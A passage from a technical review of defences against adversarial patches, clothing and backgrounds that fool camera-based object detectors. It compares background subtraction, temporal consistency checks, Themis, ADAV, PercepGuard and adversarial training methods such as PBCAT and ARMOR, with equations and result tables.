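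A patch defence can also hide a person when there is no attack, by removing harmless patterned clothing from the image. In digital tests on people wearing ordinary clothes with a random pattern, adding SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 88.5 to 48.5.

Digital results also predicted the physical ranking poorly. Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences against the final set of clothes in the digital test, but came fifth on real cloth. Zhang and colleagues think unrealistic rendering had helped it digitally.

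None of the nine defences projects the image onto a learned data manifold. The study leaves out NutNet and DIFFender, and neither it nor Zheng and colleagues' benchmark includes Ma and colleagues' diffusion defence. The clothes' success against a broad range of other defences therefore doesn't show that diffusion projection would fail too.

A diffusion-based defence may struggle with patterned clothing, which gives the model even more of the pattern to continue than a patch does. If the model redraws the whole garment, it has little more than a head and hands to show that a person is there. But disturbing the pattern might be enough, as it was in the DisPatch tests. Only a test with printed clothing can settle this, and Zheng and colleagues list clothes and cars as future work.

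Such a test would need more than one garment. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN with LGS had an AP of 0.44 against a repeating clothing texture and 98.83 against a camouflage print. With the paper's own defence, the AP was 85.94 against the repeating texture and 18.95 against the camouflage. Another option is to change the detector itself. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, did this with adversarial training designed for physical attacks, and improved detection accuracy against one clothing texture by 29.7 per cent over earlier defences.

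## Do background subtraction and frame-to-frame checks help?

Most patch defences process each frame separately. But a fixed camera also films the empty street, and it captures each passing car in many frames. Background subtraction uses footage of the empty street to pick out whatever moves, and other methods compare the detector's results from one frame to the next.

### Subtracting the empty scene

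The simplest form of background subtraction keeps a running average of the scene and updates it with every frame:

B(t) = (1 − α) B(t − 1) + α x(t).

Here x(t) is the current frame, B(t) is the background model and α is the update rate. A pixel counts as part of a moving object, or foreground, if it differs from the background by more than a threshold τ:

M(t) = 1 where |x(t) − B(t − 1)| > τ, and 0 elsewhere.

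Suppose a car stops in front of the camera and α is 0.05. After 60 frames, which take 2.4 seconds at 25 frames per second, the old scene's share of the average at the car's position is 0.95 to the power 60, or about 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent is the car, so the method has almost completely absorbed it into the background.

The car disappears from the mask even sooner. If the road has a value of 0.4, the car's roof has a value of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1, the difference falls below the threshold after 28 frames. When the car drives off after 60 frames, the model still has a value near 0.8 there, so it marks the bare road as a moving object for about a second.

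A slower update rate delays this. With α at 0.001, the car is only half absorbed after 28 seconds, but the model also takes much longer to adapt when the light changes.

### Splitting a video into two matrices

A more elaborate version processes many frames together. Each frame becomes one column of a large matrix A, which the method splits into A = L + S, where L holds the background and S holds the moving objects. If nothing in the scene changes, all the columns of L are the same, so L has rank 1. Gradual changes in light raise the rank a little. S is sparse (most of its values are zero) because moving objects usually cover a small part of each frame.

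In a simple example, a road is three pixels wide with a value of 0.4 at each pixel, and a car is one pixel wide with a value of 0.8. As the car passes, the camera records (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.8). Every value in L is 0.4, and each frame in S is 0.4 at the car's position and 0 elsewhere.

Principal component pursuit finds such a split by solving

min ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to A = L + S.

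The first term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is small when a few basic images can describe every background. The second term adds up the absolute values in S, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Bouwmans, Sobral and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* that this method is slow and needs a whole batch of frames at once. It also ignores which pixels are neighbours, although the pixels of a moving object lie together. Later versions update the split between background and foreground with each new frame, and some run in real time. But Bouwmans and colleagues found no algorithm that handled all the difficulties of real video.

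The low-rank part is a simple model of a data manifold, since it describes a flat surface that contains images of the empty scene. Projecting a frame onto this surface would remove the sheet on a car's roof but also the car, so background subtraction keeps the part that the projection would discard.

### A fixed camera, steady light and a still scene

The camera must stay fixed, because even a tiny movement shifts every edge. If a white line with a value of 0.9 shifts one pixel onto a road with a value of 0.4, the difference of 0.5 is well above the threshold. The drone that filmed Du and colleagues' car park would cause this problem constantly unless software first aligned the frames.

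The light must be steady too. A cloud that dims the street by 30 per cent lowers the road's value from 0.4 to 0.28, which is enough for the method to label the whole road as foreground. Waving branches and rippling water cause similar errors. Some versions are designed for camera shake and moving backgrounds, but they are more complicated.

### Which patterns it removes

A defender can black out every pixel outside the mask before running the detector. This removes a stationary pattern beside a moving car, such as the strips that Du and colleagues laid on the ground. But in their physical tests, the cars next to the strips were parked. A running average would absorb the parked cars into the background along with the strips, and the detector would receive a black image.

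Background subtraction does not remove a patch attached to an object, because the patch moves with the object and differs from the road. The sheet on the car roof, for example, would reach the detector unchanged. Most of the physical evidence concerns patches of this kind.

Background subtraction may be more useful as a separate alarm. If a region the size of a car moves down the street and the detector draws no box there, the system can alert a person. A pattern optimised to fool a detector has no special effect on a simple comparison of pixel values. To avoid the alarm, a car would have to match the road's colours closely or move so slowly that the background model absorbs most of it.

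Such an alarm shows that something is moving but not what it is. Shadows, headlights and dogs would also trigger it, so its value depends on how many false alarms the people watching the screens can tolerate.

### The direct evidence

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether removing the background makes classifiers more robust, using two sets of 28 by 28 pixel images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. In one version, Borji placed the objects on random noise. Borji attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in a single step.

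The classifiers did poorly on the noisy images and were much more robust once the background was removed. A classifier that received only the outlines of the foreground object did best. It was almost perfectly robust on the digits and did very well on the clothes.

This result is weak evidence that background subtraction would protect a camera-based detector. The experiment used the correct foreground masks, so it did not test whether a program can separate the object from the background. Borji therefore calls the result an upper bound on the benefit. The attack also spread faint changes over the whole image, so removing the background removed part of the attack. Background subtraction would not remove any of a printed sheet on a car, because the sheet is part of the foreground.

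Borji also suggests that background subtraction can protect against visible patches if it identifies the correct region. This is plausible for a patch beside the object but not for one on it.

### Attacks that change only the background

Removing the background should help most when the pattern isn't on the object at all, as with the strips on the ground. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, took this kind of attack further and optimised a single pattern P to replace everything around the objects in a photograph:

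x′ = M · x + (1 − M) · P,

where M is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere. On COCO photographs, the pattern lowered the mean AP of the largest YOLOv5 model from 68.9 to 26.1 out of 100. Random noise in the background lowered it only to 59.3.

The attack was much weaker on detectors it was not optimised against. Patterns optimised against 18 other detectors left the same YOLOv5 model with a mean AP between 47.9 and 56.5, so most of them lowered AP only slightly more than noise did. Objects surrounded by other objects, such as people inside a bus, were also harder to hide.

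For the physical test, the team showed the patterns on an LED screen and placed a bottle of cola in front of it. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector found the bottle, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | Ordinary background | Random noise | Pattern made for that detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 46.7 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv5x | 100 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
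| Swin Transformer | 100 | 99.3 | 4.3 |

Transfer between detectors was uneven here too. With one pattern behind the bottle, 18 of 19 detectors missed the bottle in at least 97 per cent of frames, but with another pattern, 14 of the 19 still found it more than 90 per cent of the time.

These results show that detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings. But filling the view behind a bottle with a screen is much easier than covering the road around a car with a pattern.

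*Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025) used a texture covering the whole scene to attack ObjectSeeker, a defence with a mathematical guarantee against patches. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image, which helps if one of the masks covers the patch, but a texture across the whole scene stays partly visible in every copy. In simulation, the texture lowered a small YOLOv5 model's recall for people by 43 percentage points without the defence and by 35 points with it. On a 70-inch monitor, the attack prevented detection in 70 per cent of video frames.

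Background subtraction should do better against such a texture if the texture stays still while the target moves. But an attacker with a screen could keep changing the pattern so that the screen counts as a moving object.

### A perturbation that stays the same in every frame

In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) designed an attack for fixed cameras using the same mathematics as the low-rank background model. They added one perturbation to every frame of a video and penalised its nuclear norm, which concentrated the changes in the background. An attack that instead penalised the sum of absolute changes left flickering noise on moving objects.

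On surveillance videos of pedestrians, the detector drew 6% as many boxes on the attacked video as on the clean one. On videos of a road junction, it drew 19% as many. Under the best competing attack, the figures were 63% and 34%. All of these tests were digital, so an attacker would need access to the video stream.

The perturbation's regularity should make it easy to subtract. If δ is present from the start, the background model absorbs it, and it cancels out of the comparison:

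(x + δ) − (B + δ) = x − B.

The mask would then be the same as without an attack, and blacking out the background would remove most of the perturbation, but not the part on the moving objects. Jacob and colleagues did not try this and left defences to future work.

### What the detector loses with the background

Detectors recognise a car more easily on a road than on a blank background, so removing the background can cause misses even without an attack. The bottle test gives some idea of how large this effect is, since random noise alone more than halved detection for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. But noise may also interfere with detection in ways that a plain background doesn't.

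Lian and colleagues also placed a simulated car against a plain grey background and rotated it 360 degrees. YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the three largest YOLOv5 models detected it in every frame at the 0.25 threshold, and the two smallest YOLOv5 models detected it in about 90 per cent of frames. An empty background therefore does little to impair detection when the object is large and its outline is exact.

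Neither condition is certain to hold on a street. A distant car covers few pixels, so its surroundings matter more to the detector, and a real background-subtraction mask may cut off part of the car or include its shadow. Training the detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds might accustom it to them.

### Finding a patch once and following it

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a system that removes a patch from the object itself. It relies on the observation that a patch often causes strong responses concentrated in one small area of the network's first layer. In a sample of 12,000 images, about 86 per cent of those with patches had only one cluster of strong responses, while about 80 per cent of clean images had more than three.

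Themis searches for such clusters, then covers each suspect area in turn and runs the network again. If the result changes only when one particular area is covered, Themis treats that area as the patch and masks it.

Doing the full search in every frame made processing take 3.3 times as long. Themis therefore does it in only one frame out of ten and uses optical flow to estimate where the patch moves in between. This reduced the extra time to between 15.5 and 25 per cent, depending on the detector. With specialised hardware, the system could process about 36 frames per second.

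The researchers tested Themis on Xu and colleagues' videos of people wearing the adversarial T-shirt. Without a defence, two versions of the detection system found the wearer in 4.4 and 4.8 per cent of frames. With Themis, the rate was above 93.8 per cent. Tracking the patch by optical flow instead of searching every frame lowered the rate by less than 5 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that removing a patch can restore detection on real video, but the attack was not designed to evade Themis. The defence-aware test used single ImageNet pictures instead, and added to the attacker's objective a penalty for strong first-layer responses. With this penalty, Themis's rate of correctly identifying patches fell to 82.1 per cent, but the attack itself succeeded in only 7.9 per cent of cases.

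Like the tests of several earlier defences, this one optimised the patch to avoid the search, not to keep the object hidden after masking. Themis also looks only for patches up to a fixed maximum size. The T-shirt patches covered about 2 per cent of the image on average, so the result may not hold for clothing patterned all over.

### Comparing the detector's output over time

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence for self-driving cars that uses earlier frames to check for an attack. Mu assumes that a detector should find roughly the same objects as it did half a second earlier, so ADAV computes the mean squared difference between the two sets of outputs. The difference averaged 25.5 for two clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had appeared between them.

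If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV calculates which pixels contributed most to it and masks the regions that stand out. It then runs the detector again and stores the repaired output for later comparisons.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 driving videos, with and without digitally added patches. It raised mean AP under attack from 0.22 to 0.36, recovering a little over half of the loss caused by the attack. On clean videos it lowered mean AP from 0.46 to 0.44. It flagged 95 per cent of frames with large patches but only 52 per cent of those with small ones. It ran at 56 frames per second on clean video but only 20 under attack, which is too slow to keep up with a camera recording at 25. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the defence.

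### Does the object move like its class?

PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits the class the detector gave it. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a small network to predict an object's class from the sequence of its bounding boxes alone. A person's box, for instance, is usually tall and narrow and moves more slowly than a car's. If the network's prediction differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames and gives false alarms for about 5 per cent of objects.

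The main test used patches that made a detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught nearly all of the attacks that were not designed to evade it, and 85.7 per cent of the attacks that used the largest patches and were optimised to evade it. When the attacker could alter more than half of the picture, PercepGuard caught 42 per cent, because the attacker could then change the bounding boxes as well as the label.

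Adding the speed of the camera's vehicle and the object's relative speed raised the rates to 99 and 97 per cent. These figures come from a simulator and the lower rates from real driving videos, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement. A fixed street camera already has part of this information, since its speed is always zero.

In tests on real roads, a monitor on the back of a truck or a projector in the car behind displayed images and patches. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed happened while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

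*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a later system that also corrects the label. It compares the object's appearance with its movement, including both its general path and the small jitters in its bounding boxes, and relies on the movement when the two disagree. Its correction accuracy was 92.1 per cent on one driving dataset and 72.4 per cent against attackers who adapted to the system.

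Both systems start from the detector's boxes, so when a hiding attack succeeds and there is no box, they have no track to check. The systems could still help against a patch that changes a person's label to "teddy bear", as one of Thys and colleagues' patches did, because teddy bears don't normally move like pedestrians.

### When the patch is there from the first frame

ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, or that another defence has cleaned it. In Mu's tests, the patch always appeared at least one second into the video. If the patch had been there from the start, the detector would have missed the same objects in both frames, and the comparison could have found nothing wrong.

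Even if a street camera's recording starts clean, a frame-to-frame check can miss a car that drives into view with a sheet already on its roof, because there may be no earlier frame in which the detector found that car. The detector drew no box half a second earlier, when the road was empty, and it still draws none when the hidden car is there, so the frames look consistent. The patches in the ADAV tests were easier to notice because they suppressed detections across the scene, including objects the detector had already found.

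Themis searches for the patch within a single frame, so it doesn't need the video to start without a patch in view. It can still miss a patch for up to nine frames if the car arrives just after a full search.

Background subtraction needs earlier footage of the road without the car, but it doesn't need the detector to have found the car before. The car would therefore trigger the motion alarm as it drove in, with or without a patch. If the car was already parked when the camera started, it would be part of the background, and the alarm wouldn't go off until the car drove away.

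## Does fine-tuning make a detector robust?

A motion alarm can warn an operator that the detector has missed something, but it doesn't make the detector harder to fool. Fine-tuning changes the detector by training it further on a smaller set of images. The effect on robustness depends on what those images contain, and researchers use "fine-tuning" for four different practices.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning

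The simplest kind of fine-tuning uses clean, labelled images from the site. The detector learns what cars look like from that camera and learns to ignore things there that it used to mistake for cars. Wang and colleagues credit this with removing false boxes on the side street. But none of these images contains a patch, so they don't train the detector to ignore one.

A defender can also add altered copies of the images to the training set. Wang and colleagues made ten copies of each image and randomly changed the brightness or added snow, rain, fog or autumn colours. The correct bounding boxes stay the same, so the detector learns to ignore weather and light.

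Another option is to paste patches of random colours onto the objects, with new colours in every pass through the training images. This teaches the detector to recognise a car whose roof is partly covered, but an optimised patch is much harder to resist. Suppose a patch has 100 squares, and each raises or lowers the car's score by 0.01 depending on whether it is black or white. If the colours are random, most of these effects cancel out, and the patch typically changes the score by about 0.1. An attacker who picks the harmful colour for every square lowers the score by 1, and random patches will practically never include that pattern. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a detector trained with both weather changes and random patches had a mean confidence of only 0.25 under a defence-aware patch.

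The remaining practice is to train the detector on patches optimised against it, which teaches it to ignore patterns that exploit its weaknesses. This is called adversarial training if the program keeps optimising new attacks as the detector learns.

### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to solve

min Σ max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to δ ∈ Δ,

where the minimum is over the detector's parameters and the sum runs over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the definition of an adversarial perturbation. The defender looks for the parameters that make the worst attack do the least damage.

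Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, describe the usual way to approximate this. The program takes a few images and adds a small random change δ to each. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves the value by a fixed amount α in that direction:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

The clip function sets any change beyond the limit ε back to the limit. If ε is 8 and α is 2, and the attack has already raised a pixel value by 7, another increase would bring the total change to 9, and the function would cut it to 8. The program changes and clips the images several times, then adjusts the detector's parameters once to lower the loss on the attacked images. In the next training step, it attacks the updated detector.

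The earlier two-dimensional example shows how fine-tuning on attacked cars changes a detector. The classifier computed x + 10y, and all the cars had y = 0, so training on clean cars never changed the weight of 10 on y. If the attacker may move each coordinate by 0.11, the car at (1, 0) goes to (0.89, −0.11) and scores −0.21. Training on this attacked car raises its score by changing each weight in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies, so the weight on x rises and the weight on y falls. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 1.89 and 9.89, and the attacked car scores 0.59.

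### What it costs

With ten attack steps, each update runs the network forwards and backwards about eleven times instead of once. A faster version called FreeAT uses the same backward pass to update both the attack and the detector, and processes the same images several times in a row so that the attack can build up. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that FreeAT made detectors about as robust as the full method, which took 20 times as long.

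Li and colleagues also showed that a weak test can easily make a trained detector look more robust than it is. A detector trained with a method called AARD had a reported AP of 41.5 under attack. When they ran the same type of attack with smaller steps, its AP fell to 0.7, lower than that of a detector with no adversarial training.

Making a detector robust to attacks also lowers its accuracy on clean images. How much accuracy it loses depends partly on the backbone, the part that extracts features. Developers usually train the backbone to classify ImageNet photographs before they train the whole detector. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary backbone with one already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table gives AP out of 100 for Faster R-CNN on COCO, at an IoU of 0.5. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

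| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial, adversarially trained backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 |

Even with the better backbone, the detector lost 13 points on clean images. Small objects lost the largest share of their AP. On the stricter COCO measure, their AP fell from 24.3 to 15.0 on clean images and was only 5.6 under attack. This is a serious drawback for a camera high above a street, where every car appears small.

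Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues tried it as a form of fine-tuning on aerial images and found it highly unstable, with bad results in every setting. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how much difference better tuning would have made.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, a network's accuracy on new images usually keeps improving, or at least doesn't fall much, however long training continues. Rice and colleagues found that robustness behaves differently. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the error rate on new images under attack fell to 43.2 per cent and then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end. Meanwhile, the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent. They call this robust overfitting. (Wang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the loss of clean accuracy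 that comes with robustness.)

The best remedy tested was early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from before its robustness declined. It matched the gains of nearly all the newer forms of adversarial training, and no other single remedy did clearly better.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse when the attacker is allowed to change each pixel by a larger amount. A patch changes its pixels far more than these experiments allowed but covers only part of the image, so it is unclear whether adversarial training with patches overfits more or less.

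Early stopping requires labelled images that the detector doesn't train on, and a single site has few to spare. Wang and colleagues had 843 labelled images from the side street and kept 63 for testing. If a defender also used those 63 to choose when to stop training, the test would no longer be fair.

### Why training on faint changes carries over poorly

Most adversarial training lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested classifiers trained this way against digital simulations of two physical attacks. One put an optimised pattern on the frames of a person's glasses, and the other put stickers on stop signs. Under strong attacks, the best of these classifiers recognised fewer than 40 per cent of the faces and fewer than half of the stop signs.

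The training had worked against the attacks it was designed for. One face classifier was still 73.6 per cent accurate when the attacker could change every pixel value by 8 steps, while an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the training's failure against physical attacks to a mismatch between those attacks and the ones used in training.

A likely explanation is that a network trained on faint changes learns to rely less on faint details. That doesn't help against a patch, which can put strong edges and colours in front of the camera. Training protects against changes in the set Δ, and a printed patch lies far outside Δ when each pixel can change by only 8 steps.

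Wu and colleagues changed Δ to match the threat. Their program slides a grey rectangle over the image to find where it most disrupts the classifier, then optimises the pixels inside it. A classifier trained on these rectangles was over 90 per cent accurate under the stop-sign attack, although none of the rectangles was shaped like the stickers. The test used only 40 images of stop signs, and a classifier, unlike a detector, doesn't have to find the sign in a street scene.

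### Road signs in realistic light

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) applied patch-based adversarial training to detectors. They built a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs and worked out the angle and lighting of each sign, so that a program could paste in a patch with matching perspective and brightness. The attacker had the detector's parameters and made one patch for each type of sign, using five photographs. The table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified, with and without adversarial training.

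| Patch | Faster R-CNN | With training | YOLOF | With training | DINO | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15.4 | 3.8 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0 | 13.9 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 3.6 |

Training almost cancelled the effect of the smallest patch, but YOLOF still missed more than half of the signs under the largest patch. On clean images, the trained detectors did about as well as the ordinary ones or better. The paper's conclusion mentions a loss of about 5 points of mean AP, which doesn't match these results.

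The trained DINO detector missed fewer signs with patches than without. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches.

Because the results were so good, Hingun and colleagues looked for stronger attacks. On a simpler version of the benchmark, they optimised a separate small patch for each sign. This raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 16.0 per cent on the trained Faster R-CNN and from 17.7 to 28.2 per cent on YOLOF. They concluded only tentatively that the detectors were robust and called for further research.

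Part of the success may come from the realistic setting, which also weakened attacks on ordinary detectors. The small patch succeeded against the ordinary Faster R-CNN in 73.1 per cent of cases on synthetic signs and 39.2 per cent on real ones. Road signs are also flat, rigid and standardised, so they are easier to protect than people in patterned clothes.

### Attacking the trained detector again

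Later research is less encouraging about training on a collection of finished patches. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on images with that patch, and then optimised a new patch against the trained detector. They repeated this cycle several times.

The trained detectors all resisted the original patch better than the untrained one did, but newly optimised patches still worked. The detectors' AP for people was 0.58 to 0.59 without an attack and 0.52 when the people carried plain grey squares. When each round of training used only the latest patch, optimised patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average. Detectors trained on three new patches per round, without the old ones, became worse at resisting some of the earlier patches. Keeping all the old patches in the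 training set fixed this, but new attacks still lowered AP below the level for grey squares.

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They kept the patches fixed while the detector trained, so it could learn to recognise those particular patterns, and their evidence is strongest against this limited form of adversarial training. In the REAP experiments, the program kept optimising new patches during training. Doing the same with patches as thoroughly optimised as Bayer and colleagues' would take a long time, since each took about 3.5 hours.

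### PBCAT: small patches and faint changes together

The defence PBCAT, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps optimising attacks during training and also prepares the detector for patterns that cover a whole garment. Training with large patches would seem the obvious way to do this, but it made the detectors less robust, possibly because a large patch destroys too much of the object. PBCAT instead combines a small, strong patch on the object with faint changes to the entire image:

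min E[ max L(f(x + M · δ_p + δ_g), y) ].

Here δ_p is the patch, which may change each pixel value by up to 64 steps out of 255, and δ_g is the faint change, with a limit of 4 steps. The mask M is 1 where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere.

The program gives each labelled object a 50 per cent chance of receiving a patch. It places the patch at a random position near the object's centre, because the detector could use a patch in a fixed position to infer the box's position. It then divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. If a person's box is 100 by 200 pixels, the full patch measures about 63 by 63 pixels and covers a fifth of the box, while the 32 remaining squares cover a tenth.

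This selection keeps the amount of computation manageable. Earlier patch training for classifiers tried many positions and then ran a separate attack at the best one. With five objects in an image, ten candidate positions and 30 attack steps, Wu and colleagues' method would need 200 passes through the network for each update. PBCAT uses FreeAT to get the gradients for the patches, the faint changes and the detector from a single pass. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, the 2023 method with the adversarially trained backbone.

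Li and colleagues tested the detectors on people, using attacks optimised against each defended system. The table gives AP out of 100 for Faster R-CNN. Thys and colleagues designed the patch, and Hu and colleagues designed the two clothing attacks, the repeating texture and the camouflage. The patch tests used photographs, and the clothing tests used rendered people.

| Defence | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage | Photographs, no attack | Rendered people, no attack |
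|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 96.8 | 81.9 |
| MTD (adversarial training) | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| AdvOD (adversarial training) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 95.4 | 92.5 |

None of the ten defences without adversarial training had an AP above 6 against either kind of clothing. AdvOD did much better, although it was trained only on faint changes. Such training therefore carries over to physical attacks to some extent, and in this test it beat defences designed for patches. PBCAT did better still, and neither clothing design was in its training data.

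Both parts of the attack are necessary. Training with patches alone achieved almost nothing, with an AP of 35.4 under the patch attack and below 2 against the clothes. Adding the faint changes raised AP to 72.8 against the patch, but only to 24.9 and 19.5 against the clothes, which is worse than AdvOD. Selecting the sensitive squares raised AP against the clothes to the values in the table. (For the repeating texture, the paper gives 63.3 in this comparison and 60.2 in the main one.) Choosing half of the squares at random instead gave only 14.2 against the repeating texture.

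The results are less even on other detectors, so a defender can't assume that the Faster R-CNN results will hold for another model. With PBCAT, DN-DETR had an AP of 56.8 against the camouflage but only 16.8 against the repeating texture. FCOS had an AP of 26.0 against the camouflage and 55.1 against the repeating texture.

PBCAT's clean accuracy may also be lower on a street than in these tests. AdvOD lost only 0.3 points on the photographs of people, but 13 points on COCO, which has many kinds of objects and many small ones. PBCAT uses the same basic method, so its accuracy could drop similarly on images like those in COCO.

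Attacks made for an undefended detector had little effect. AP was 90.9 under one set of transferred patches and 86.3 under the dog patches. In four real videos of people in the patterned clothes, the PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames. Li and colleagues consider digital tests sufficient because attacks usually weaken when printed. That is reasonable for a single attack, but Zhang and colleagues' clothing tests showed that digital results can rank defences wrongly.

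### A few hundred images from one camera

PBCAT trained on 118,287 labelled COCO images, about 150 times the 780 that Wang and colleagues used to train on the side street. Its backbone had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs. The car park dataset has only 541 images. Fine-tuning on clean images, weather changes or random patches is feasible with so few images, because the program can generate the changes. Wang and colleagues point out that a camera site has plenty of footage but few labels, since someone has to draw the boxes by hand.

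An operator could avoid the shortage by starting with a detector that is already robust. This is difficult for the YOLO family, which many cameras use. Li and colleagues left YOLO out of the PBCAT tests because its backbones are custom designs and no adversarially trained versions were available. They expect the method to work on YOLO if someone trains its backbones adversarially.

The detector would then have to adapt to the site without losing its robustness. In the 2023 experiments, AP under attack was 32.2 when the backbone's learning rate during fine-tuning was a tenth of the usual rate, and 21.2 at the full rate. Both detectors were fine-tuned on attacked images. Fine-tuning on clean images from the site would not train the detector to resist attacks, so it could reduce robustness more. The operator would need to optimise new patches against the fine-tuned detector to find out.

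## What happens when background removal and fine-tuning are combined?

ARMOR (Adversarial Robustness with Manifold-Oriented Training), a defence that Wang, Lau and colleagues introduced in 2026, adapts on-manifold training to sites with few labelled images. It fine-tunes a detector on a few hundred images from one site, blacking out the background in some of them instead of using a generative model, and pasting patches of random colours onto the cars instead of optimised attacks. It therefore needs only the bounding boxes that any detector needs for fine-tuning.

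### Three phases of training

Wang and colleagues fine-tune a YOLOv3 detector already trained to find cars in overhead images. They train it first on raw images from the site, then on the same images with everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out, and finally on a mixture of the two. They also add random weather effects and put a patch of random colours in the middle of each car's box.

If the mask M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, masking turns an image x into

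P(x) = M · x.

In a row of four pixels with values (0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4), a car occupies the middle two. Masking the background gives (0, 0.8, 0.7, 0), and masking again changes nothing. This result is also closer to the original than any other image that is black outside the middle two pixels, so masking is a true projection onto the set of such images.

That set is very different from the data manifold, however. It includes images with static inside the boxes and excludes almost every frame the camera records, because the road around a car isn't black. Wang and colleagues use masking anyway because it removes details they consider irrelevant to finding cars. They also point out that removing the background doesn't make a model robust by itself. For example, classifiers trained on handwritten digits are easy to attack even though the digits are on a plain black background.

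At test time, every image enters the network raw, so ARMOR never projects its input. It couldn't mask a new frame the way it masks training images, because it would need the boxes that the detector is supposed to find. The masked images affect only the detector's parameters, and the detector runs as fast as any other YOLOv3 model.

### Results on the side street

The main test uses 843 images from Du and colleagues' side street. The first 780 are for training and the other 63 are for testing. Wang and colleagues pasted the patches onto the cars digitally. The table gives the mean confidence on the cars. The fine-tuned detector trained on the same images with weather effects, but without masking or random patches.

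| Patch on the cars | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Transfer | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Compared with the fine-tuned detector, ARMOR scored 0.04 lower on clean images and 0.48 higher under the defence-aware patch. It even scored higher against patches made to defeat it than the fine-tuned detector did against patches made for the public model.

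Wang and colleagues also added other defences to the fine-tuned detector, including PAD, a method based on JPEG compression, and randomised smoothing, which averages results over noisy copies of the image. With each of these, the detector's mean confidence was at most 0.48 under the transfer patch and 0.30 under the defence-aware patch. If anything, the comparison put ARMOR at a disadvantage, because it was tested on a patch optimised against ARMOR itself, while the other defences were tested on a patch optimised against the fine-tuned detector alone. In one example image, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered.

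The mean score of 0.62 doesn't show how many cars the detector finds. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 27 per cent are below the usual threshold of 0.5. The same calculation gives about 8 per cent for the transfer patch. Both estimates are rough, because detector scores often cluster near 0 and 1. Du and colleagues plotted the share of frames with a detection at every threshold, which would have been more useful here than the mean.

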